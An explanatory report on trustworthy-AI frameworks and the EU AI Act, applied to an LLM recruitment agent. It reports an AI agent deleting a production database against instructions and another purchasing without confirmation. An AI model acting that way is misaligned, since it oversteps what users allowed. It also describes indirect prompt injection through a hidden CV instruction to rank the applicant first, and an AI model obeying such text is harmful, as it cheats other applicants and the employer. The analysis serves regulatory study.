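# Trustworthy AI Frameworks in the EU and Elsewhere: What They Demand of Predictability and Accountability in AI Agents

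## What Trustworthy AI frameworks are and why they matter for AI agents

Trustworthy AI frameworks are the ethical guidelines, risk-management frameworks, technical standards and laws that set the conditions an AI system must meet before people may rely on it. Governments, standards bodies and companies have written many of them since the late 2010s, and their conditions partly overlap. Nearly all include accountability. Some list predictable behaviour by name, while others include it under a related term such as reliability or robustness.

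Trustworthy AI frameworks share the idea that people need grounds for relying on an AI system. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page that gathers definitions from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI committee of two international standards organisations, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". A vendor's assurance does not meet this definition if nobody can check it. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020), also published by BIS, the Indian standards bureau, cautions that the label "trustworthy AI" is insufficient until someone specifies who trusts whom, and in what respect.

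### LLM agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text. An LLM agent is an AI system in which such a model plans steps and carries them out through tools such as email, databases or a browser. Ordinary software gives the model a goal and a description of the available tools. The model then writes a request to use a tool, and the software executes the request and adds the result to the model's input. This loop repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or some limit stops it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines agents by the same loop and adds the condition that human oversight happens much less often than the agent acts.

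Other definitions are wider. The terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines an AI agent as any automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals, which would include a robot vacuum cleaner. EU law does not define AI agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the EU AI Act regulates "AI systems" whatever their architecture, and that an LLM agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, has since added the term "Agentic AI", but only as an example of emerging technology in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems.

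Recruitment is a typical use. Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one post and uses an AI agent to handle them. The agent opens each CV in the employer's applicant database, compares it with the job requirements and ranks the candidates. It then emails the top ten an invitation to interview and the rest a rejection. A recruiter looks at the shortlist but does not read the CVs below it. A software company built the agent on a language model rented from an AI developer. Under the Act, the software company is the agent's provider because it puts the system on the market under its own name. The employer is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority in a professional setting.

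If a chatbot misreads a CV, the recruiter may notice the mistake in its summary, but an agent may have sent the rejection before anyone looks. Syed and colleagues attribute this difference to several features of agents, including their long runs, their access to outside systems and the small number of human checkpoints. Long runs matter because each step relies on the result of the previous one. If the agent misreads the dates of a candidate's last job, the ranking and the email can both be wrong even if it makes no further mistakes. If every step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, then a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99 per cent per step, a run of 50 steps succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. Real agents often notice and repair their own mistakes, so the formula overstates the risk of failure for some tasks, but it explains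 why an agent with a low error rate per step can still fail often on long tasks.

An agent with access to outside systems also reads text written by strangers. Language models do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from other text they read. A job applicant can exploit this by hiding a line in their CV that tells the model to rank them first. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In one benchmark that Syed and colleagues review, it succeeded in roughly one case in four against an agent built on GPT-4, a model from 2023.

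Agents have also done damage without any attacker. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An agent can also act unlawfully when carrying out an innocent request. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests agents with ordinary user requests that they can carry out either within EU law or in breach of it.

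### Predictability

ISO/IEC 22989 defines predictability as the property of an AI system that "enables reliable assumptions by stakeholders about the output". According to the entry's source note, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 adapted this wording from an earlier ISO/IEC report. The original concerned what people can assume about a system's processing of their personal data, and the committee replaced the data with "outputs". The word "output" suits a system that returns one answer. The definition in the BIS edition of ISO/IEC TR 24028 fits an agent better because it describes predictability as people's ability to infer the system's next actions in a given environment. People can have that ability without being able to explain the actions, just as a commuter can predict what a lift will do without knowing its control logic.

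The predictability of an LLM agent is how reliably people can anticipate what it will do and when it will fail. It depends on who is dealing with the agent, so the same agent may be fairly predictable to the engineers who test it daily and quite opaque to a job applicant.

Accuracy is different from predictability. Two recruitment agents might each handle 950 of 1,000 CVs correctly. One always fails on the same 50, which are scans of paper documents, while the other fails on a different 50 each time it runs, with no pattern to the failures. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy scores do not capture this difference. The employer can send scanned CVs to a human and leave the rest to the first agent, but it would have to check all 1,000 to catch the second agent's errors.

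*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens its legal analysis with a 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office. The agent found suppliers for the drinks that staff wanted and adjusted its stock sensibly. It also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to people who asked, and announced that it would deliver goods in person in a blue blazer and red tie. Anthropic repeated the trial months later with better models and a second agent as "CEO", and results in its own offices improved a good deal. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Good results in one office were a poor guide to results in another, which is a problem for anyone who writes a test requirement. Much stronger models have come out since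 these trials.

An agent can also be predictable without producing the same output every time. A hiring agent may word its emails differently on every run and still be predictable in everything that matters to the candidates. Deterministic software, which gives identical output for identical input, can still be hard to predict if changing one comma in a CV moves the candidate forty places in the ranking. Predictability also doesn't make conduct acceptable. An employer should not use an agent that rejects every applicant with a gap in employment, even though that agent is predictable.

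Researchers often use "predictability" more narrowly than the ISO definition does. Rabanser and colleagues use it only for whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. They treat repeatable behaviour (consistency) and steadiness under changed conditions (robustness) as separate dimensions of reliability. All three fit the broader ISO sense because they help people form expectations. The group also adopts a principle from aviation and nuclear engineering that a system which fails in expected ways is preferable to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. That seems right where a single failure can do serious harm and someone is ready to act on the warning. But most users of a tool that suggests synonyms would sensibly choose the lower failure rate.

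### Accountability

The ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 documents describe accountability in two different ways. TR 24028 defines it as a property that lets people trace an action uniquely to the entity that performed it. ISO/IEC 22989 ties it to an allocated responsibility, which may be based on regulation, agreement or delegation. A note in the SC 42 collection adds that a person or organisation is accountable for something, to someone, through particular means and according to particular criteria.

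Accountability in the fuller sense is an identifiable party's duty to explain and justify a system's conduct, and to face consequences for it. Tracing what the system did is necessary for this but not enough. A log may prove that a recruitment agent sent a rejection at 14:03, but the candidate may still have nobody to argue with. The accountable party is always a person or an organisation. TR 24028 cites a 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an advisory body, that an AI-driven system cannot be autonomous in the legal sense.

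The report's examples show why responsibility needs to be allocated carefully. A doctor who uses AI for a diagnosis can answer for the result because the doctor has the expertise to weigh the system's output and takes responsibility for doing so. A rejected job applicant lacks that expertise and may be unable to understand the decision, so, in the words of the BIS edition, the "chain of responsibility needs to be well identified". For the recruitment agent, that chain runs through the employer, the software company and the model developer, and each can try to shift responsibility to the next.

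Unpredictable behaviour makes it easier to deflect blame. If an agent's failures follow no pattern, its provider can argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the one that caused harm. Accountability rules have to specify in advance whether that is a valid defence.

### Four kinds of instrument

Demands for predictability and accountability come in documents of very unequal force.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows from a breach |
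|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical guideline | Expert groups, governments, companies | Nobody in law | Criticism and loss of reputation |
| Voluntary risk framework | Usually a public agency, with industry advice | Organisations that choose to adopt it | No penalty in itself; customers or insurers may object |
| Technical standard | Committees of experts at standards bodies | Organisations that adopt it or accept it in a contract | A lost certificate or a contract claim |
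| Binding law | Legislatures | Everyone within its scope | Orders, fines, removal from the market |

The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for Trustworthy AI belong in the top row, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, belongs in the row below. ISO/IEC 22989 is a technical standard. National standards bodies help draft such standards through committees like SC 42, and ISO/IEC describe their use as voluntary.

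The AI Act is binding law. The AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, can order the companies it supervises to correct a breach and can fine them. A 2026 EU regulation also lets it impose periodic penalty payments on a company that ignores such an order or refuses an inspection. These payments can be up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day.

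In practice, these instruments depend on one another, so a document that is not legally binding can still determine what most companies do. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requested and the EU's Official Journal cites. A company that follows one benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat it as meeting the legal duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, the Commission presents its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models (models able to do many different tasks, such as LLMs) as a comparable tool, although following the code brings no such presumption.

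### The EU AI Act's risk tiers and dates

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk into which the Act sorts AI systems. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk systems are legal but subject to the Act's main technical duties. Systems such as chatbots and image generators are subject to transparency duties, chiefly to disclose that people are dealing with AI or AI-made content. All other systems are minimal risk, and the Act leaves them largely unregulated. General-purpose AI models have separate rules, which apply to the developer of the model an agent is built on.

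An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, regulated under the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I; robot-assisted surgery is an example. It can also have an intended purpose in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include education, employment and the administration of justice. The recruitment agent qualifies through Annex III. Nannini and colleagues place it under point 4(a), and the Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example.

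An agent's risk tier depends on its intended purpose, not on how powerful its tools are. The same model with the same access to email and databases would normally fall outside the high-risk tier if it were used to chase unpaid invoices. So would a coding agent like the one that deleted Replit's database. Syed and colleagues instead propose ranking deployments by how severe and how reversible their failures are. Their scale puts code deployment and recruitment at the same level.

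Scholars disagree about how well the Act's structure fits agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks after release, and clearly separated roles for the companies involved, and that agents strain all three assumptions. Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act already covers the relevant risks in principle, and that a provider should begin with an inventory of everything its agent does, touches and affects. The two groups are closer than their framing suggests on the agents that are hardest to predict, because Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably after release cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

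The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, mainly because the standards and national authorities that companies need were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
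| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties for new systems and the AI Office's enforcement powers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-made content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including recruitment |
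| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The software company in the example can therefore sell its recruitment agent until December 2027 without meeting the high-risk duties, though data protection law applies throughout. An agent already on the market by then comes under those duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The law firm Cooley reads this exemption as covering further units of the same type and model as long as the design stays materially unchanged. Providers often replace an agent's underlying language model with a newer one, so how many agents stay exempt will depend largely on whether authorities treat such a replacement as a significant change.

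## The ethical principles and what they say about reliability and accountability

In June 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel of 52 people from companies, universities and civil society. It asked the group for ethics guidelines and for policy and investment recommendations. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group's work, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the guidelines came out nine months later. The December 2018 draft drew more than 500 comments, according to the Commission's official page on the guidelines, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group presented the final text on 8 April 2019.

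The Guidelines define Trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. They leave lawfulness to existing law and address the other two components. They start from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people can learn what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it reached a decision. They derive seven requirements from these principles: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data handling, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

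The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI set out seven requirements. Predictability falls under technical robustness and safety, which the guidelines link to the prevention of harm. Accountability is a separate requirement, which they link to fairness.

### Technical robustness and safety

This requirement covers resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability, and reproducibility. The group wrote it years before companies sold LLM agents, but most of it applies to those agents too.

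A fallback plan specifies what happens when something goes wrong. In the Guidelines' two examples, the system switches from a statistical method to fixed rules or asks a human operator before continuing. A recruitment agent could stop and ask a recruiter whenever a CV fails to open or contains text addressed to the model. On accuracy, the group accepted that some errors are unavoidable and wanted the system to indicate how likely they are.

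The Guidelines describe a reliable system as one that works properly across a range of inputs and situations. A reproducible system behaves the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions, which is roughly what Rabanser and colleagues call consistency. The group wanted reproducibility because scientists and policymakers cannot accurately describe a system whose behaviour changes each time they test it.

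A year later the group tightened its definition of reliability. In the glossary of the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a system is reliable if it "behaves as expected, even for novel inputs". This is close to the ISO definition of predictability, because both depend on what people expect. Showing that a system meets the new definition is much harder, because a tester can run the agent on a chosen range of inputs, but no finite set of tests covers inputs that nobody has thought of. Every CV the recruitment agent receives is a new input.

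A provider can at least estimate the failure rate from a sample. If the agent handles 300 randomly chosen CVs without an error, the provider can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate on similar CVs is below about 1 per cent. This estimate holds only while the applicants and any tricks they use stay similar. The definition also does not specify whose expectations count. The engineers may expect the agent to mark applicants down for a gap in employment, while the applicant has no idea that it does.

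An LLM agent usually fails a literal test of reproducibility because the model picks its words partly at random. The ALTAI glossary has a looser definition of reproducibility, the "closeness" between two results from the same input. The group gave no figure for how close the results must be, so somebody still has to decide.

The same glossary gives a rule of thumb that applies especially well to agents: other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. The group conceded that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable, and an agent that sends 390 rejections in an afternoon is an obvious example. By the group's reasoning, that agent's provider should do more testing than the maker of a tool that only drafts the emails.

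### Accountability

The Guidelines divide accountability into auditability, the minimisation and reporting of negative impacts, trade-offs, and redress.

Auditability means that internal or external auditors can assess a system's algorithms, data and design processes. The group wanted independent audits to be possible for any system that affects fundamental rights, as a hiring system does. An auditor of the recruitment agent would need at least a log of its tool calls, the version of the language model and the instructions that the software company gave it. The company may well regard those instructions as a trade secret. The group holds that intellectual property need not always be openly available, but this doesn't settle how much an auditor may see in confidence.

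On negative impacts, the group wanted organisations to be able to report the actions that led to an outcome and respond to its consequences. It also wanted protection for whistle-blowers, trade unions and NGOs that raise legitimate concerns.

The requirements can conflict. A complete record of what the agent read makes an audit easier but stores more personal data about 400 applicants. The group expected organisations to acknowledge such conflicts, weigh the risks and document their reasons. The 2019 text adds that if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the project should not go ahead in that form. ALTAI, the version that companies fill in, repeats most of the passage but omits that sentence, which was the only part that could have stopped a project.

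Redress is what someone can obtain after an unjust outcome. ALTAI includes the idea of "redress by design", which means planning from the start how to detect and correct "wrong decisions taken by a perfectly functioning system". For example, a good candidate may be denied an interview because her CV is oddly formatted, even though no component malfunctioned. The group thinks she should still be able to get the decision corrected.

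The ALTAI definition of accountability is weaker. It covers responsibility for one's actions and the ability to explain them, but allows accountability without legal consequences. The group's example is a technology company that stays out of facial recognition for ethical reasons although no law forbids it. The company is restraining itself, but it isn't accountable "to someone", as the SC 42 note requires, because nobody outside the company can demand an explanation if it reverses its decision.

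### ALTAI's questions and the evidence they require

The Guidelines came with a pilot version of the assessment list. More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020), and the group held fifty in-depth interviews with companies. The group published the final list in July 2020 as a document and an online tool. It recommends that the list be filled in by a team that includes developers, lawyers, procurement officers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. Organisations may skip questions or add their own. Most of the list consists of yes-or-no questions that begin with "Did you".

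Suppose the software company completes the list for its recruitment agent. One question is whether it tested if "specific contexts or conditions need to be taken into account" to ensure reproducibility. The company has the agent rank the same 400 CVs ten times. Seven candidates make the top ten in every run, and the other three places rotate among a dozen people. The shortlist changes more when the company shuffles the order of the CVs. The company can truthfully answer yes, because the answer depends only on whether it ran the test, not on the result. A competitor whose agent produces an almost entirely new shortlist each time could also answer yes if it ran the test.

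A more useful answer would include the results and the conditions in which they hold. PANELFIT's *Reliability and reproducibility*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, recommends documenting the assumptions and conditions under which the designers meant a system to be used, because the system may slowly drift away from them. For the recruitment agent, that record might cover the languages of the CVs, the number of applicants per vacancy and the kinds of job.

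The group also asks whether the company has a mechanism for deciding when changes to a system merit a new review of its robustness and safety. The company might answer yes because it repeats its tests whenever it switches to a new language model. But some agents also change between switches, for example by storing notes from earlier tasks. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of AI systems that modify themselves. In an experiment by Roesner and Kohno, a system that could rewrite its own instructions encountered practice tasks involving websites with self-signed security certificates, and it added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further training rounds on clean tasks. A company that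 reviewed its agent only when the model changed would miss this problem but could still answer yes to the group's question.

On accountability, the group asks of any application that can harm individuals: "have redress by design mechanisms been put in place?" The company could point to an email address at the bottom of each rejection, because the question does not require anyone to read the messages, reply within a set time or have the power to reopen a decision. Better evidence would be the number of complaints, how long each took and the share that led to a changed decision. The employer holds most of that evidence. The list is for both developers and deployers, but it does not divide the questions between them, so each company could reasonably assume that the other handles complaints.

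Some of the group's questions are hard to apply to agents. One asks how an organisation handles results with a low confidence score, which is a low estimated probability that the output is correct. An image classifier attaches such a score to every answer, but a recruitment agent that has read a CV, ranked it and sent an email produces no single score for the whole run. The company would have to decide at which step to obtain a score, and then check whether it is reliable.

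The group stated in 2019 that completing the list "is not evidence of legal compliance" (quoted in *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*), and the 2020 edition offers no guarantee that an assessed system meets the seven requirements. The online tool draws a chart of how well a system adheres to each requirement. *How to complete ALTAI*, the Insight Centre's instructions for the tool, explains that the chart reflects the organisation's own answers and serves only to identify areas for improvement. A team that answers honestly can learn a good deal from the list, but an outsider can learn from the chart only how the company rates its own product.

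### The OECD and UNESCO principles

Two international organisations adopted similar principles. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019, six weeks after the EU group published its Guidelines. This standard, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), has five principles, which the OECD revised in 2024. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* in 2021. A UNESCO flyer about it, which has the same title, lists ten principles. Both organisations use "AI actors" for the people and organisations that play an active part in a system's life cycle.

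| | Reliable behaviour | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2024 wording | Systems should "function appropriately" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions. People should be able to override, repair or retire a system that shows "undesired behaviour". | AI actors are accountable for "the proper functioning of AI systems", according to their roles. They should keep data, processes and decisions traceable and manage risks throughout. |
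| UNESCO, 2021 | The principle is "safety and security". AI actors should avoid and address unwanted harms and vulnerabilities to attack. | The principle is "responsibility and accountability". Responsibility for decisions based on an AI system should always be attributable to AI actors. Audits and impact assessments should support this. |

The OECD's wording comes closer than UNESCO's to demanding predictability, though neither principle mentions repeatable results. Under the OECD principle, AI systems should "function appropriately" even under foreseeable misuse. Hiding an instruction in a CV is a foreseeable misuse, so a recruitment agent that obeys the instruction does not meet this standard. UNESCO's principle is about harm, so an agent that produces a different shortlist every day would breach it only if the variation hurt someone. However, UNESCO also makes thorough monitoring throughout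 the life cycle an essential requirement for trustworthiness, and monitoring would at least reveal that the shortlists vary.

UNESCO is firmer on accountability. It says responsibility must always end with a person or an organisation. The OECD makes AI actors' accountability depend on their roles, the context and the "state of the art". If nobody yet knows how to make an agent consistent over long tasks, a provider could argue that it is not at fault for the inconsistency.

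The OECD's 2024 revision also moved traceability and risk management from the robustness principle to the accountability principle. The OECD now expects AI actors to co-operate on risk with their suppliers and users. This suits the case of the recruitment agent, because the software company cannot examine the model it rents as closely as the model's developer can.

Neither the OECD's recommendation nor UNESCO's is legally binding, so a rejected applicant could not sue under either. The OECD's is a political commitment, and member states apply UNESCO's voluntarily.

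### Which principles reached the AI Act

The EU went further than the OECD and UNESCO by turning part of its guidelines into law. Recital 27 of the AI Act links the Act to those guidelines. Recitals are numbered introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. They create no duties themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles that do.

Recital 27 lists the group's seven requirements as non-binding principles and explains all of them except accountability. It describes technical robustness and safety as robustness when problems occur, resilience against attempts to misuse or alter the system, and minimising unintended harm, but it does not mention reproducibility.

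The Act's binding articles make human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency mandatory for high-risk systems. Accountability has no article of its own, but the Act covers much of it through duties to keep records, document the system and assign responsibilities, with fines for breaches. The legislators left societal and environmental well-being, and the participation of affected people in a system's design, mainly to voluntary codes of conduct. Recital 27 names the seven principles as a basis for those codes.

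The Act also leaves robustness and most of accountability voluntary for agents outside the high-risk tier, such as one that chases unpaid invoices. The group had written its requirements for all AI systems, but the legislators made them stricter for some uses and left them as advice for most.

ALLAI, a Dutch organisation founded by three members of the expert group, worries that the advice is losing influence. Its *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) argues that the AI Act deals with the lawful component of Trustworthy AI, while the seven requirements express the ethical and robust components. It also points out that the first draft of the code of practice for general-purpose AI models dropped "trustworthy" from its title and referred only to EU law. The final code of 2025 does mention trustworthy AI in its statement of objectives, but ALLAI's broader concern remains reasonable,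 because a company with many legal duties has little reason to spend money on voluntary ones.

### Objections to the principles

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that lists like the EU group's borrow from medical ethics without the institutions that make medical ethics work. Doctors and patients share the aim of restoring health. The medical profession has long-established norms and tested ways of applying them, and a doctor who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise. AI development had no equivalent. The software company behind the recruitment agent serves its owners and its customer, the employer, and has no professional duty to the applicant.

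Defenders of principles reply that they were always a starting point. *Evolving with innovation* (2024), an OECD blog post, argues that because the principles are non-binding, governments with different legal systems can adapt them at a manageable pace. By then 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, had endorsed the OECD's principles. The post also concedes that principles "alone cannot shape trustworthy AI". The AI Act is good evidence for the defenders' view, since a voluntary text became the basis for duties enforced by fines within about five years.

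But the Act addresses only part of Mittelstadt's criticism. It introduces sanctions for some systems, but his complaint about missing methods still holds. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the British research programme Responsible AI UK, finds an emerging consensus on principles that include accountability and robustness. It also finds that organisations still struggle to apply these principles in daily operations, and that ambiguity arises when engineers turn regulation into software requirements. The ALTAI question about reproducibility is an example, because people can agree that an agent's results should be reproducible but disagree about how similar two shortlists have to be.

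A different complaint concerns who wrote the Guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who belonged to the group, accused it of "ethics washing" in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He counted four ethicists among the 52 members and thought industry had far too much weight. He had worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the social scoring of citizens. He said other members had some of these removed and the rest softened into "concerns". *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a response to the draft by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reports similar criticism of business influence. It adds that members had too little time to deliberate and met in 14 parallel working groups.

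The group's composition is a reason to read the Guidelines suspiciously, but it doesn't show which parts are wrong. The group defined reliability in a way that industry would struggle to satisfy. The Guidelines are industry-friendly in that they set no thresholds or prohibitions, and on that point Metzinger's criticism fits what the group published. EU legislators later banned social scoring, one of his red lines, in the AI Act, but left military systems outside the Act's scope. Metzinger still considered the Guidelines the best text of their kind then available.

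In a 2024 article in *Regulation & Governance*, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt criticise the law that followed, arguing that the EU conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Under the Act, a high-risk system may go on the market once its provider has reduced the remaining risks to a level judged acceptable. The EU then presents such systems as trustworthy and expects citizens to trust them. After reviewing research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, they conclude that trust depends on much more than acceptable risk, and that the EU is overselling what its regulation can do. People may distrust a system that meets every requirement, or trust one that does not deserve it.

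An employer's recruitment agent might wrongly reject 2 per cent of qualified applicants. The provider, and perhaps an authority, may find that acceptable because human recruiters do worse. But a qualified applicant may still have no good reason to trust the agent if she cannot find out whether it wrongly rejected her. The EU's best defence is that a law needs a threshold someone can apply, and an authority can inspect a risk assessment but can hardly order the public to feel confident. This defence justifies the Act's method but not its use of the word "trustworthy", because passing shows only that the assessors found a system's risks tolerable.

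### Trusting a machine or relying on it

Some philosophers think the phrase "trustworthy AI" is a mistake. They draw on a distinction between trust and reliance that Annette Baier made in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). People who rely on a shelf to hold their books are disappointed if it collapses, but they feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, because they had counted on the friend's goodwill. On this view, trust requires someone who can have goodwill or recognise an obligation. Metzinger applied the point to the EU group's work, arguing that only people can be trustworthy and that a story about trustworthy machines mainly helps those who sell them.

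Giacomo Zanotti and colleagues defend the phrase "trustworthy AI" in *Keep trusting!* (2024). They accept that AI systems have no goodwill but deny that trustworthiness must mean the same for a machine as for a person. For AI, it could mean reliability together with morally important features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. This is close to how the EU group used the word. But a person can check whether an agent treats applicants fairly and still only be relying on it, so it is unclear what the word "trust" adds.

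Romaric Jannel and Jonathan Tallant (2026) separate two questions that people in the dispute tend to confuse: whether something deserves trust, and whether it is the kind of thing anyone could trust at all. People who think today's AI systems are not that kind of thing can still read "Trustworthy AI" as a claim about the people and institutions that build, use and supervise them. The EU group had partly adopted this reading in 2019, when it wrote that trustworthiness concerns all the actors and processes around a system as well as the system itself.

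The distinction between reliance and trust affects what a framework should demand. An employer that merely relies on an AI recruitment agent needs evidence of how the agent behaves and when it fails, as it would for a lift. An applicant has no such evidence and no say in whether the employer uses the agent. If she trusts anyone, it is the employer and the software company, and to trust them she needs to know they will have to answer for a wrong rejection.

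## What the EU AI Act demands of a high-risk agent's behaviour

The AI Act sets no general standard of behaviour for AI agents. Its requirements on testing, accuracy and robustness apply only to high-risk systems, so a provider has to classify its agent to know whether it must meet them. The provider does this itself before putting the agent on the market, but market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can later overrule its classification.

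The most detailed guidance on classification is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May and open for consultation until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by year-end, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, still expect the guidelines to influence how regulators read the Act and what they enforce first.

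### Intended purpose and the Article 6(3) exemption

An agent falls under Annex III if its intended purpose includes a use listed there. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, and the evidence for it includes instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. A software company that advertises its agent for finding the ten best applicants has declared a recruitment purpose, even if its engineers intended a different use. The agent is high-risk as soon as the company offers it for sale, even if no employer has used it.

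This definition is hardest to apply to general-purpose agents, such as office assistants that attempt any task a user requests. If a provider presents its assistant as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would count those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Terms of service that forbid use in recruitment would not exclude that use if the provider's advertising shows the assistant sorting CVs.

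Business groups object that this would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI (Borak, 2026, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*). They have a point, because any agent that can open files and read email can also sort CVs. Its provider would have to meet the high-risk duties or exclude every Annex III use in everything it publishes. But a looser rule would let a company sell a recruitment agent as an office assistant. An employer that used it for hiring could then legally become its provider, despite being far less able to test the agent than the company that built it.

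Article 6(3) exempts some systems even though their purpose is on the Annex III list. The provider must show that the system does one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It looks for patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
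- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

A system needs to meet only one of these conditions to be exempt, and the provider does not have to prove separately that the risk is low. But a system that profiles people is never exempt. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their likely performance at work. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. An authority can fine the provider if it finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk duties.

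The European Commission reads the four conditions narrowly. In its examples, software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for performs a procedural task. Software that scores documents or labels them "useful" or "less useful" does not, because its output is likely to affect what the human assessor concludes.

### Classifying the recruitment agent

The recruitment agent's sales material gives it a recruitment purpose. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, and it expressly includes analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The agent does all of these, so it is high-risk unless Article 6(3) exempts it.

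The European Commission gives examples of recruitment software on both sides of that line.

| What the software does | Classification if a separate product did only this |
|---|---|
| Organises CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
| Confirms a professional licence in an official register | Exempt |
| Writes a job description from qualifications that a recruiter has chosen | Exempt |
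| Chooses the qualifications itself and writes the job description | High-risk |
| Scores or ranks candidates against the job requirements | High-risk |
| Acknowledges applications by email | Exempt |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt |

Ranking applicants meets none of the exemption's conditions because it is itself an assessment. It is almost certainly profiling too, since the agent uses personal data to judge how well each applicant would do the job, and profiling alone would rule out an exemption.

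Under the Commission's draft, the software company could not limit the high-risk duties to the ranking module by splitting the agent into modules. The draft treats linked AI systems as one system where they have a combined purpose or joint outputs that materially influence a decision about a person. The same applies to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox reads this to mean that authorities would assess split architectures as a whole.

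A module stays exempt only if it is separable and its output could not materially influence the assessment. A calendar tool that books interviews with candidates a recruiter has already picked would qualify. The recruitment agent's filing step probably would not, because the ranking depends on it. For example, if the filing step loses a page of a scanned CV, the candidate drops down the list.

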